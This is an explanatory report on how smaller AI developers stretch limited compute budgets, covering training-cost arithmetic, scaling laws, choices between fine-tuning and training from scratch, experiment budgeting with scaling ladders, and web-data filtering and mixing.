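# How smaller AI developers get more from limited compute: data curation, distillation, efficient architectures and the evidence on their returns

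## What training costs and what counts as an efficiency gain

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do coding assistants. Building one takes people, text and, above all, computing power, or compute. Training runs for days or months on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The few companies that train the most capable models with the most compute are called frontier developers. Smaller developers, meaning teams with roughly a tenth of that compute or less, range from university groups to funded start-ups.

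More compute generally makes a better model, so smaller developers start at a disadvantage. They try to compensate by choosing better text, learning from stronger models, changing the network's design, or starting from a model someone else has already trained. Published claims of tenfold or larger savings are common. Judging them requires knowing what a training run costs and exactly what a technique saves.

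### Parameters, tokens, loss and the stages of training

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Loss measures the average error in these predictions. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over the text, so lower is better. A loss of 2.16 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is about 12%.

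Developers train models in stages. Pretraining is the main run. It uses general text and usually takes most of the tokens. Mid-training is a later run on selected text, such as mathematics or code. Post-training shapes behavior and reasoning. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts and answers. It often also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model learns by attempting tasks whose answers a program can check.

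### Counting the operations

The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. The total follows from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, needs two rounds of the same size: one to find how the loss depends on each parameter, and one to carry the error signal back to the previous layer. That adds 4N. The sum is 6N per token, and over the whole run

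C = 6ND.

This leaves out the compute used to compare each token with earlier ones, which is minor for short texts but grows with length. In a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, N includes only the active parameters, those that process the token. Reinforcement learning has to be counted differently because the model must generate its attempts (at 2N per token) before it can be trained on them.

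Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of text takes about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP (6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1.6 × 10¹¹). *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit number format for the Nvidia H100, a common training GPU. The peak is half that in the 16-bit formats long standard for training. Real runs lose time to moving data, so a reasonable sustained rate is 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of the 16-bit peak. At that rate, the run takes about 5,300 GPU-hours, which is four weeks on one eight-GPU server or three and a half days on 64 GPUs.

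The cost of that run depends on the month. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on November 28, 2026, so the run would cost about $16,000. Six weeks earlier, an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those rates the same run costs from $15,000 to $19,000. Long contracts can be cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. A team that had locked in the lower rate would pay about $9,000.

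The costs above are for a single training run that works the first time. Developers also pay for trial runs, failed runs and data preparation, which can make up most of the total cost. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far less compute than the frontier developers, still use much more of it on experiments than on final training runs. The cost quoted for training a model usually covers only the final run.

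### The scaling law and the balance between size and data

Given a compute budget, a team can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss, helps to choose. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the results with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

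E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The middle term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the last term is the loss added by having finite data. All five constants depend on the text, the network design and how the text is split into tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found problems with the original fit and refitted the DeepMind data in 2024, getting roughly E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. With these values, the loss for the example model is 1.82 + 0.17 + 0.17 = 2.16.

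The exponents are small, so returns diminish quickly. Halving both penalties takes about seven times the parameters and seven times the tokens, and therefore close to fifty times the compute. Ten times the compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss.

The best split between parameters and tokens minimizes L while holding 6ND fixed. At the optimum, shifting a little compute from parameters to tokens leaves the loss unchanged, which happens when a·A/N^a equals b·B/D^b. Because a and b are nearly equal, N and D should each grow roughly with the square root of compute. In practice this means about 20 tokens per parameter, as in the worked example. DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat the company's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters, about a fifth of the tokens and a similar compute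 budget.

Before that, developers had guidance from Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended in 2020 putting more of any extra compute into parameters than into data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trace the error in this split to several causes that later work identified: the 2020 experiments used small models, left some parameters out of the count, and kept the warm-up phase of training at a fixed length. Correcting the split required no new hardware or new ideas about networks, so the improvement was purely a gain in efficiency.

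Even so, many teams now ignore the Chinchilla ratio on purpose. The rule minimizes the cost of training and takes no account of what happens afterwards, when each token that the model processes for a user costs about 2N operations. A smaller model is cheaper every time somebody uses it, and it fits on cheaper hardware. Under the refitted formula, these three models all reach the same loss:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per token in use (FLOP) |
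|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 400 billion | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 8 × 10⁹ |
| 8 billion | 160 billion | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 16 × 10⁹ |
| 16 billion | 92 billion | 8.9 × 10²¹ | 32 × 10⁹ |

Halving the model's size takes 25% more training compute and two and a half times as much text, but the smaller model uses half as much compute for every token it processes in use. These savings exceed the extra training compute once users have put about 240 billion tokens through the model, which happens quickly for a popular service but may never happen for a research prototype. Meta went much further in 2024, when it trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. At such ratios the formula is an extrapolation, and it assumes that the additional text is new and as good as the rest.

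### Putting a number on a gain

Techniques differ in what they change, so researchers convert their effects into a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a technique cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old training recipe needs 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.16 and a new one needs half as much, the gain is 2.

Often an experimenter has only two losses measured at equal compute and must use the scaling law to convert the difference into an efficiency gain. Near the worked example, doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 0.04, so a technique that lowers it by 0.04 without extra compute has a gain of about 2. A reduction of 0.01 corresponds to a gain of 1.2. Small differences in loss can therefore be worth real money, though they are also close in size to the random variation between two runs of the same recipe.

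Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where training with the new method on C/f(C) matches the old method on C. The gain can therefore change with scale. Switching from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's, for example, makes little difference at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate a 3.7-fold gain at the scale of leading models in 2023, assuming developers had followed the older rule until then. A reported gain is incomplete without the scale at which it was found.

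The size of an efficiency gain also depends on how performance is measured. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to write training examples for smaller Qwen models. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, the apparent saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, and several orders of magnitude on MATH, a mathematics test. These results don't show that the method saves a factor of a hundred in general.

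A team also can't estimate its total savings by multiplying the gains from separate techniques. Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of well-known improvements and found that the combination needed 7.9 times less compute than their baseline, while multiplying the separate gains gave an estimate of 21.7 times less.

### Four savings that share a name

"Efficient" can mean that a model took less compute to train, needed less data, has fewer parameters, or takes less compute to run. People often don't say which they mean, but the models in the table above rank differently on each measure. The 4-billion-parameter model is efficient for a company with many users because it takes the least compute to run, but it takes the most to train. A team short of text, say for a language with few written sources, would prefer the 16-billion-parameter model, which needs only 92 billion tokens but takes more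 compute to train than the balanced model and twice as much to run.

Parameter counts are also misleading for mixture-of-experts models. Such a model may hold 100 billion parameters but use only 10 billion per token. Its training compute is then similar to that of a 10-billion-parameter model, but running it still requires memory for all 100 billion. Some techniques, such as storing the trained parameters in fewer bits, make a model cheaper to run but don't reduce the compute used to train it.

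Published comparisons mix these measures. As evidence on what learning from stronger models can save, Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, and OpenAI's "mini" models, which plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Epoch concedes that it is unclear how either the saving in data or the saving in model size maps onto compute. If parameter counts are equal, a training run with a sixth of the tokens uses a sixth of the FLOP, by C = 6ND. But this leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model and to generate the examples. Whether to include it depends on whose costs are being measured. A start-up that rents access to the stronger model pays only for the text, while the model's original developer also paid to train it.

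### Three budgets and the frontier

At $2.95 an hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a dollar buys about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The following table divides smaller developers very roughly into three classes and uses one budget to represent each. It assumes that a developer spends the whole budget on a single training run with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Budget | H100-hours | Training compute (FLOP) | Balanced model |
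|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1,700 | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 4.5 billion parameters, 90 billion tokens |
| $500,000 | 170,000 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 45 billion parameters, 900 billion tokens |
| $50 million | 17 million | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 450 billion parameters, 9 trillion tokens |

A student or a single research group can afford to spend thousands of dollars. Spending hundreds of thousands takes a grant, a sponsor or a young company, and spending tens of millions takes a well-funded company. Each step multiplies the compute by a hundred but the balanced model size by only ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, provides a partial check on the last row. Anthropic described its training cost as a few tens of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* infers from this that training used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

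Not long ago, $50 million would have paid for a run near the frontier, but it no longer does. The largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is twenty times the last row of the table and would cost roughly a billion dollars at the same rental rate. Newer runs may well be larger. 吕 (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra, its biggest training project up to the model's release in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs. If each GPU sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second for three months (an illustration, since neither figure is public), the total would be about 8 × 10²⁶.

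Single runs understate the difference, because frontier developers use most of their chips for other things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates everything that five of them used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025, counted in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
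| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

A fleet the size of OpenAI's could deliver the 5,300 GPU-hours of the worked example in about eleven seconds, and the 17 million GPU-hours of the $50 million run in about ten hours. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to serving users in 2025, but the other half is still far more than a smaller developer can rent. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A smaller developer on a flat budget would need a new fivefold efficiency gain every year to avoid falling further behind.

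### Who gets the gain

The gap with the largest developers doesn't matter to some teams. A group that wants a model for one language or one kind of document has a fixed target, so a technique that cuts the cost of reaching it by a factor of three is worth the same whether or not OpenAI has it too.

An efficiency gain does not necessarily help a small developer compete with the frontier, since large developers can usually copy whatever it publishes. Epoch AI points out that if both sides benefit equally from a technique, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold. The change in the gap depends on the ratio of their gains. If a technique multiplies the small developer's effective compute by 3 and the large developer's by 1.5, the effective gap shrinks from tenfold to fivefold. If the gains are reversed, it widens to twentyfold. The gap can widen in this way because some techniques save more compute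 at larger scale.

Each technique should therefore be judged by whether it helps the small team more than the large one. A team that releases its models and papers openly gains little from secrecy, and staff carry know-how in both directions when they change employers. Learning from a stronger model looks more promising, because every developer behind the frontier has one to learn from. A frontier developer can use its best model to train its own smaller ones, but it has no stronger model to help train the best one.

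## Choosing a starting point and dividing the budget

A team first decides how much of someone else's work to reuse. It can post-train a released model, continue that model's pretraining on new text, train a small model from scratch, or train a large mixture of experts from scratch. Each successive option gives the team more control over the result and usually costs more.

### Four routes

The cheapest option is to post-train an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly $1,000 of H100 time at $2.95 an hour. Training only adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to the model, costs even less. Post-training can change whether a model follows instructions, reasons at length or calls software tools in the right format. It does much less to add knowledge the model never acquired,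 and it normally leaves the network design and the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) unchanged. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts and trains open models, recommends spending a few days on prompting, tools and post-training with a current open model, and considering pretraining a new one only if that falls short.

The business-software company ServiceNow took this route in 2025 with Apriel Nemotron 15B. According to ServiceNow's *The Apriel model family*, the team added layers to the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo-Base to reach 15 billion parameters, then trained the result on 68 billion tokens, mostly reasoning text. It then fine-tuned separate versions for function calling, document retrieval and mathematics, merged them, and finished with reinforcement learning. The 68-billion-token stage comes to about 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, or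 $12,500. It counts as a short continued pretraining, which reasoning projects often include. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes a similar pipeline on a single server, with four passes over 35 billion tokens before the later stages. ServiceNow reports that a later 15-billion-parameter Apriel model matched Qwen3 235B on a composite benchmark index, though the Qwen model has nearly 16 times as many parameters.

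A developer that builds on a released model inherits its licence and usually cannot find out what text it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. In August 2026, seven of the top ten models by tokens handled on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were Chinese-built open-weight models. Some government and defence customers may refuse a product built on a Chinese model.

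Continued pretraining resumes a model's next-token training on new text, typically tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. It can add a language or a technical field and let the model handle longer text, but the model may forget some of what it knew. Domyn, an Italian company that sells to regulated industries, warns that continuing from a model already tuned to follow instructions can make it worse at following them unless the team carefully controls the data mix and training settings. Teams also usually keep the original tokenizer, so a language that it splits into many short pieces still takes more compute to process.

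*Domyn-Small*, by Angarano, Bertolotti and colleagues, describes one such project. In 2024 Domyn had trained Italia 10B, a 10-billion-parameter model, on about 9 trillion tokens. Instead of starting again, the team trained that model on another 503 billion tokens, doubling the share of mathematics to 10% and making a quarter of the mix instruction-style examples. To limit forgetting, it set the peak learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter adjustment, to about one-fifteenth of what a fresh run would use. The run took 77,000 GPU-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia model, and used 3.0 × 10²² FLOP, about 6% of the compute used to train Italia 10B.

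Angarano and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 12.3 billion tokens, before using reinforcement learning and training on pairs of better and worse answers. The stages after fine-tuning raised the score on the hardest subset of GPQA from 35.9% to 50.0%. On AIME 2025, a competition-mathematics test, Domyn-Small scored 35.7%, against 70.4% for Olmo 3 7B and 90.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. Angarano and colleagues attribute the gap partly to unfinished reinforcement learning and partly to the 2024 base model, which predates the common use of pretraining for reasoning, but they ran no experiment to separate the two causes. Domyn-Small also generates only about a third as many tokens per reasoning problem as the other two models, which reduces the compute needed to run it but may make it fail some hard problems. The published stage-by-stage scores begin after fine-tuning, so they don't show what effect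 the 77,000 GPU-hours had.

Domyn released the model under the permissive MIT licence. It could write the summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires because it had trained the base model itself. A team that continues training someone else's model can describe in detail only the text it added.

Training from scratch lets a team choose the tokenizer, the network design, every document and the licence, but it also makes the team responsible for all the data. Hugging Face gives three reasons for a company to do it: highly specialized text, unusual hardware, or a regulator who wants to know exactly what went into the model. Its own SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2025, was meant to run on phones. The team trained it on 11 trillion tokens, more than 3,600 per parameter, because a model that small takes little compute to run. Training used 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take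 137,000 H100-hours at the sustained rate assumed so far. The run actually took 276,480, including some downtime, so it's prudent to double a first estimate.

A large mixture of experts offers the same freedom and stores far more parameters for the same training compute. Marin, an open model-building project led by Percy Liang of Stanford, trained one in 2026 with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team published a predicted loss of 2.252 before launch, and the run achieved a lower one. The difficulty is memory. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so this model would fill at least 26 H100s before processing any text. Arcee AI, a US start-up, also trained a large mixture of experts, Trinity Large. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) is at the expensive end, with a trillion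 parameters, 32 billion of them active, and 15.5 trillion training tokens.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | H100 rental, ideal run | Memory for 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apriel Nemotron 15B (68 billion tokens) | 6.1 × 10²¹ | $12,500 | 30 GB |
| Domyn-Small (503 billion tokens) | 3.0 × 10²² | $62,000 | 20 GB |
| SmolLM3 | 2.0 × 10²³ | $410,000 | 6 GB |
| Marin's 129-billion-parameter model | 1.0 × 10²³ | $205,000 | 258 GB |
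| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | $6.1 million | 2,000 GB |

The first two rows exclude the training of the base model. Marin's run used half the compute of SmolLM3 for a model with 43 times the parameters, so a larger model doesn't always take more compute to train. For most teams, the sensible choice is the route that uses the least compute and can still make the change they need. Pruning, which removes parts of a larger model and retrains the rest, is another way to avoid training from scratch.

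### How much to spend on experiments

Companies rarely disclose how much of their compute goes to experiments, but MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) had to reveal part of the answer when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, Denain and Wu (2026) used the companies' filings to find their research and development (R&D) spending on compute over a year, which was $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai. They then estimated the cost of the released models' final training runs, matching each year of spending to models released one quarter later.

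Epoch estimated the cost of training each model by dividing its estimated FLOP by the FLOP a GPU actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by an hourly price. Neither the GPU's actual output nor the price is public, so Epoch assumed that pretraining achieves 15–35% of the chip's peak rate and that a GPU-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. It repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from distributions around those ranges. Final training runs made up an estimated 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Epoch had earlier estimated the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, when its R&D compute spending was about $5 billion.

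Besides experiments, the remainder covers generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. Idle time between trial runs also costs money, so experiments may account for a smaller share of actual operations than of spending.

A company behind the frontier can learn from papers and rivals' products which ideas work, so in principle it needs fewer experiments and can put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's ratio fits this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's ratio also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models the ratio drops to 12.2%, though that is too low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo experiments. With only three companies and estimates this uncertain, the data can't show whether companies behind the frontier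 put a larger share of their compute into final runs.

A single project that starts from a proven recipe can use most of its compute for the main training run. Hugging Face reports that pretraining SmolLM3 took 437,760 GPU-hours, of which the main run used 63%. Over 100 ablations, test runs that each change one thing, used 26%, and a restart and debugging used the other 11%. These figures omit the earlier research on datasets and on SmolLM2, from which the team took its recipe.

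### The scaling ladder

Ablations help a team choose a recipe. A scaling ladder then tests whether the recipe will work at full size:

1. Train several small models with the same recipe, each with a few times the compute of the one before.
2. Fit a scaling law to their final losses.
3. Use the curve to predict the next rung, and write the prediction down before training it.
4. If the rung lands on the curve, refit and continue to the final run. If it misses, stop and find out why.

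Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models to predict the test scores of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The small models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the researchers trained one model of each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Together these runs used 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1% of the compute for the two larger models. The researchers fitted one curve to predict the loss on the correct answers from model size and amount of data, and an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points on four of eight tests, and the average error across all eight was about 4 points.

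Loss is easier to forecast. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one model in its Delphi series, reports that a forecast published before a 10²³ FLOP run came within 0.2% of the final loss. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of the series description, says the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run.

Suppose a team has $500,000 for a model trained from scratch, and calls each $5,000, or 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, one unit. It might divide its 100 units as follows, close to SmolLM3's proportions:

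| Use | Units | What they buy |
|---|---|---|
| Ablations | 15 | About 85 runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens |
| Scaling ladder | 5 | Five rungs (2.9 units), plus repeats and tuning |
| Final pretraining run | 60 | 35 billion parameters, 690 billion tokens |
| Post-training | 10 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Reserve | 10 | Failed runs, a restart |

With 20 tokens per parameter and the refitted Chinchilla formula standing in for real measurements, the ladder would look like this:

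| Units | Parameters | Loss | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.63 billion | 2.66 | Fit |
| 0.06 | 1.1 billion | 2.51 | Fit |
| 0.2 | 2.0 billion | 2.37 | Fit |
| 0.6 | 3.5 billion | 2.28 | Fit |
| 2 | 6.3 billion | 2.19 | Predict, then check |
| 60 | 35 billion | 2.02 | Predict |

If the 2-unit rung reaches a loss of 2.23 instead of the expected 2.19, the team should not launch the full run. At that size, a sound recipe would reach 2.23 with half the compute, so the fault could waste 30 of the 60 units. Finding it takes less than 3 units. A team on the post-training route can often skip the ladder because it has enough compute to test its recipe on the full-size model.

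### How small runs mislead

The most damaging failure is a reversal, in which the method that does better at small scale does worse at large scale. For example, a change might lower the loss by 0.03 on the 0.06-unit rung but make the loss fall a little more slowly as compute grows, with the reducible part shrinking as C^−0.165 instead of C^−0.178. At 0.6 units, the change would still lower the loss, but only by 0.006. The curves would cross near 1.7 units, and in the final run the change would raise the loss by 0.01. A team that tested only on the smallest rung would have adopted the change because it could not have seen the lead shrinking across several sizes.

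Hugging Face's rule is that any change that hurts at small scale can be safely discarded, while any change that helps needs a longer test. This saves money, but it risks discarding techniques that help only at large scale.

Poor tuning can also produce a false ranking of methods. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters under many random hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a team fixes before training. With 4 or 16 settings per model size, they could not fit a reliable scaling law. With 64 the law was visible, but it predicted larger models accurately only with 256. Smaller models were more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a team tries only a handful of settings per method, its ranking may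 reflect which method happened to get good ones. Thorough searches are practical at this size, since a single billion-parameter run uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. Transferring the best settings to a large model is a separate problem.

Even well-tuned curves become unreliable far from the data. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers with normalization layers, which keep the signals inside the network at a steady scale, placed either before or after each block. Placing them before was better at the sizes tested, but the forecast for larger sizes depended on how the curves were fitted. Placing them after was forecast to eventually do better when each design had its own irreducible loss (the E of the scaling law), but not when both shared one E. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers remove the largest runs from a ladder and see the forecasts for still larger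 runs get worse. The largest run is therefore the last one to cut, even though it uses the most compute.

Choosing data this way is harder because lower loss no longer indicates better data. Hugging Face points out that Wikipedia is easier to predict than ordinary web pages, but that doesn't make a model trained on it more capable. Teams instead compare benchmark scores and measure how often small models rank two datasets in the same order as large models do. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls this decision accuracy. Ten datasets form 45 pairs, so a small model that orders 36 of them correctly scores 80%.

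Some evidence supports using small models to choose training data for larger ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared models of 37 million and 760 million parameters, the larger using 370 times as much compute, and found that their losses on target examples were closely correlated, though slightly less so on some tasks. Even with a high correlation, small and large models can rank two datasets of nearly equal quality differently, and those are the choices a team needs help with. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites work in which small models stopped being valid guides to data selection once other training settings changed. It argues that only additional larger runs can establish whether a small-scale result carries over.

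Some benchmarks are too hard to measure progress in small models. Delphi models score near chance on them below about 10²¹ FLOP, a range that includes three of the four rungs used for the fit in the example. Noisy scores are also a problem. Bhagia and colleagues found larger forecast errors on tests where a small model's results fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of its run.

Finally, the large run may use code that the small runs did not. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3's training after a trillion tokens because of a bug in the software that splits a model's layers across GPUs. More than a hundred ablations had not revealed the bug because the 1-billion-parameter test models each fit on one GPU.

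## Filtering, mixing and reusing training data

Many of the choices a team tests on its scaling ladder are about text. The compute budget determines how many tokens the model trains on, and the team decides which ones. Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The version the DataComp-LM (DCLM) project prepared in 2024 holds 240 trillion tokens, more than 250 times what a balanced model can train on with the $500,000 budget. A team with that budget can discard nearly all of it, and scoring a page takes far less compute than training on it. On a larger budget, the good pages run out, and the team has to accept worse ones, repeat the good ones or make new ones.

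### From web page to document

Common Crawl stores pages as HTML, so an extraction program has to separate the text from menus, advertisements and scripts. Lenient extraction settings leave in text such as cookie notices, which the model then uses compute learning to predict, while strict settings remove tables, code and equations that no later step can restore.

Simple rules then discard whole documents. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied DCLM's rules to a random sample of the archive and measured how much text survived:

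| Filter | What it requires | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | At least two common English words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Few duplicated lines, paragraphs or phrases within the document | 45.3% |
| English | A high enough score from a small language classifier | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb recipe | All of the above and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | The RefinedWeb recipe, deduplication and a learned quality classifier | 2.1% |

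Every rule also removes some good text. The repetition rule removes some song lyrics and source code, and the English classifier removes some pages that mix languages. Rules written for English fail in other languages, since a rule that requires English stop words would reject Hindi pages. For *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, built a separate pipeline for each of 13 languages.

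Deduplication removes copies of the same document. Comparing every pair of pages would take far too long, so most teams use MinHash. It cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words, turns each run into a number with a hash function, and keeps the smallest number. It repeats this with about a hundred hash functions. The probability that two documents have the same minimum for a given hash function equals the fraction of their distinct word runs that appear in both, so documents whose lists of minimums mostly match are likely near-copies.

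Removing more duplicates doesn't always improve training data. When Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face built the FineWeb corpus in 2024, deduplicating all the web crawls together brought almost no benefit. In one old crawl, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the text removed, presumably because people copy and keep good pages. The team deduplicated each crawl separately instead. Small trials also understate the effect of duplication, because a small random sample rarely contains two copies of the same page.

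### Learned quality classifiers

The strictest step is a classifier trained on examples to recognize good text. DCLM used fastText, which averages numerical representations of a document's words and short phrases and turns the result into a score. It needs little enough compute to run on ordinary processors. The positive examples were instruction-and-answer texts and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and the negative examples were ordinary web pages. DCLM kept the best-scoring tenth. FineWeb-Edu, also from 2024, used Llama 3 70B to rate about 460,000 pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict those ratings. Filtering with this classifier kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

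The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM projects both tested their filters by training identical models on different text. In models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, FineWeb-Edu's filter raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. DCLM also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 64% on MMLU, while Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much training compute.

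A classifier selects text that resembles its examples, so using examples that look like exam questions favours exam scores. Mohri and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which quality classifiers improved benchmark results without necessarily lowering the loss on high-quality text. They also cite a 2021 study in which aggressive filtering hurt performance. A team whose users want fiction or informal conversation should therefore test its model on those directly.

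Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, put quality into the scaling law itself:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D^b Q^g).

Q measures how much of the information in the text is usable, on a scale from 0 to 1, and g is fitted from experiments. Lower quality acts like a smaller dataset. In a standard result for yes-or-no labels, for example, flipping a random 10% of them is equivalent to shrinking a clean dataset to (1 − 2 × 0.1)², or 64%, of its size. Subramanyam and colleagues tested the formula on translation and language modelling by adding noise to clean text at seven levels. In the formula, low quality reduces the effective amount of data by the same factor for small and large models, but this doesn't hold for real web pages.

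### Mixing and ordering the sources

After filtering, developers must decide how much text to use from each source, such as web pages, code, mathematics and encyclopedias. *MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta did this for a family of reasoning models with fewer than a billion parameters. They trained models on all the sources, then on all but one, and compared the losses on small probe sets of code, mathematics and general knowledge. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu raised the loss most on all three, even code. Code helped with mathematics more than mathematical web pages helped with code, and Wikipedia helped little with either.

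To set the proportions, the team used influence scores. A training document pushes the parameters in some direction, and the score estimates whether a push in that direction would lower the loss on a probe set. Sources whose documents had higher scores got a larger share. The main run had two phases of 2 trillion tokens each. Multiplying each share by 2 trillion and dividing by the size of the source gives the number of passes over it:

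| Source | Size (billion tokens) | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1,300 | 63.8% | 54.8% | 1.8 |
| StarCoder (code) | 264 | 10.7% | 0.5% | 0.8 |
| OpenWebMath | 12.6 | 6.9% | 23.3% | 48 |
| FineMath | 34 | none | 8.0% | 4.7 |
| Wikipedia | 3.7 | 5.0% | 0.1% | 28 |

Forty-eight passes over OpenWebMath is a lot. The score has no term for repetition, so it can't show whether the fortieth pass still helps.

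Developers now commonly put the most valuable text late in a training run. The learning rate falls towards the end, so later text overwrites less of what the model has just learned. Zhao and colleagues saw the loss on school mathematics problems drop sharply early in the second phase, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the order from that of adding more mathematics. In two further phases of 100 billion tokens each, they used the model's own influence scores to discard documents that would raise the probe loss, and stopped when most scores were zero or negative.

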